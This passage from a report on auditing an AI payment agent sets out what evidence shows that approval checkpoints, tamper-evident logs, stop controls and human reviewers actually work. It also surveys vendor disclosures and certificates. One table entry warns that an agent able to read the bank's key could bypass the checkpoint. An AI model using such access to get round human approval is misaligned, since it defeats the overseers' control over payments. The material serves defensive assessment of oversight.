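| A person approves every payment above 50,000 euros | The bank's list, with each payment matched to an earlier approval | A written policy or a picture of the approval screen | Many payments just below the threshold |
| The agent cannot bypass the checkpoint | The harness holds a call from a script, and the bank rejects the agent's credentials | An instruction in the prompt, or the agent's assurance | The agent can read a file containing the bank's key |
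| An approval covers one exact payment | Failed attempts to change the amount or account and to reuse the approval | A database field that contains "approved" | Nobody can say what the reviewer saw |
| Reviewers catch bad payments | Results of seeded tests, including wrongful refusals | A count of approvals, or training certificates | Nearly every approval takes a few seconds |
| The log is complete | A full match with the bank's records in both directions | Unbroken sequence numbers | The company wants to draw the sample from the log |
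| The log is tamper-evident | Damaged copies fail against a hash held outside | The words "immutable" or "blockchain" | One administrator holds the key and the deletion rights |
| Staff can stop the agent | A timed exercise that includes queued payments | A stop button in a demonstration | Nobody knows who may press it at night |
| An outside auditor has checked the controls | A type 2 report whose scope, period and tests include them | A logo on a website | The agent is newer than the report |

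Items in the "insufficient" column are still worth collecting. The written policy, for instance, gives the assessor the standard for judging the bank's list.

### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose a short form, the Auditability Card, that anyone offering an agent system could fill in. Five of its questions match their conditions for a sound audit, and the sixth is about what happens when logs are missing. They partly filled in a card for Aegis as an example. The last column shows what the invoice company might write.

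| Question | Aegis | The invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls with their values, output, time and decision | Calls to the bank, ledger, supplier file and email |
| Which phases does the record cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation | The same phases, plus expired requests and handovers between agents |
| Which rules can software check? | Configurable structural rules | The amount threshold, and that the approver did not create the supplier |
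| Which chain of responsibility is available? | The immediate caller and session; only part of the chain behind them | Invoice agent, payment agent and named reviewer |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain | The same, plus a nightly hash sent to the auditor |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery; outside evidence is necessary | Bank and email records can replace some details, but not the approver's name |

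The card's main benefit is that a supplier has to admit gaps in writing, as in the Aegis entries on delegation and recovery. It takes little time to fill in, and Nian and colleagues suggest that agent frameworks could generate part of it from their settings, which would leave less room for wishful answers. The entries are still claims that the assessor has to test. The card also covers the audit trail more fully than the checkpoint, so a buyer should add questions about the reviewers' catch rate and the time needed to stop an agent.

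### What outsiders can learn

A company that is only considering an agent cannot yet run these tests and has to start with the vendor's documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a survey of agent products, collected such documents for 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It recorded 45 items about each agent but did not test how the agents behave. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries but made substantive comments on only four of the 30.

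Public documents were most informative about features. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four that run autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Ten agents displayed detailed traces of their actions, while 12 offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit.

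Evidence of performance was much scarcer. The developers of 25 agents had published no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. A gap in the Index means the researchers found nothing public, so the vendor may have the control or test result but keep it private. Products may also have changed in the year since. A buyer can ask the vendor about each gap and write the answer into the contract.

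The assessor has to see the customer's own settings, because how a particular customer uses an agent can't be determined from the vendor's documents. In HubSpot's Breeze, an action that a customer sets up requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. One customer could therefore have a working checkpoint while another, with the same product and the same vendor documents, has none.

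Companies' reports about themselves have similar limits. Russo and Choi's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reviewed submissions from 31 organisations to a reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. Of these, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to its tools, data, connected systems and surroundings. For a payment agent, most of the controls are in that wider system, so an assessment of the model alone would miss them. Because the organisations described their own practices, even the eight reports do not establish that the assessments were good.

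### What a certificate adds

Certificates are more common than test results. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for all but five of the 30 agents. HubSpot, for example, lists SOC 2 among its certifications and had an outside firm run penetration tests, but it published neither the methods nor the results.

If a SOC 2 report shows that an independent accountant has tested how a vendor grants its staff access to customers' data, an assessor doesn't have to repeat that test for the invoice company. But the report covers the vendor's system as the vendor describes it, so it cannot show that the invoice company set its threshold correctly or that Keller reads what she approves. Such reports usually list controls that customers have to operate themselves, and payment approval may well be one of them.

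The assessor should therefore ask for the full report and first read the system description to see whether the agent is in scope. The dates come next, because a report for January to June is no evidence about an agent that the vendor launched in August. The tests and exceptions then show what the auditor did and what went wrong. Finally, the assessor should check whether the report excludes any subcontractors, such as the provider of the language model or the company that stores the logs.

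An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the organisation's process for managing AI, so it cannot replace any of the assessor's tests.

### Objections to testing reviewers

Staff who suspect a test may work more carefully than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high. An announced week of observation will mostly show how people work when they know they are being watched. This is less of a problem if planted requests arrive at random throughout the year, because reviewers get used to the chance of a test as part of their ordinary work, and any extra care it produces also protects real payments. The company should tell reviewers that tests occur without saying when. It should also keep testing after the results look good, because they may no longer apply once testing stops.

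Reviewers may be inattentive even when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and 86% still approved the dangerous command. The assessor can compare review times from before and after the programme began. If they doubled, the earlier catch rate was probably lower than the rate measured in the tests.

The objection that such monitoring is surveillance is harder to answer, because seeded tests deceive employees and a company can use review times to rush people or find someone to blame. Mitchell and colleagues raise this concern, but they also insist that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. If a company declined to test its reviewers in order to protect them, it would leave them responsible for a control that nobody knows to be effective.

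The small number of tests is a practical reason to be cautious about disciplining reviewers who miss planted invoices. A reviewer who catches half of all bad invoices has about a 1 in 16 chance of missing four planted ones in a row, so a manager who acted on such a result would often be punishing bad luck. LatticeFlow's advice to look for reviewers whose decisions deviate from the norm has the same weakness in a department with 20 large invoices a month. An unusual pattern may be a reason to talk to a reviewer, or it may only mean that the reviewer handles the difficult suppliers.

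The company can limit the intrusion by agreeing the rules with staff or their representatives beforehand. Reviewers would see their own results, managers would see only the department's total, and the company would delete individual times after a short period unless a dispute required them. It would use the results to change the screen, the threshold or the number of requests, not to set pay. These promises are difficult to keep in a very small team. If Keller and one colleague are the only reviewers and one of them learns the total, that person can subtract their own score to find the other's.
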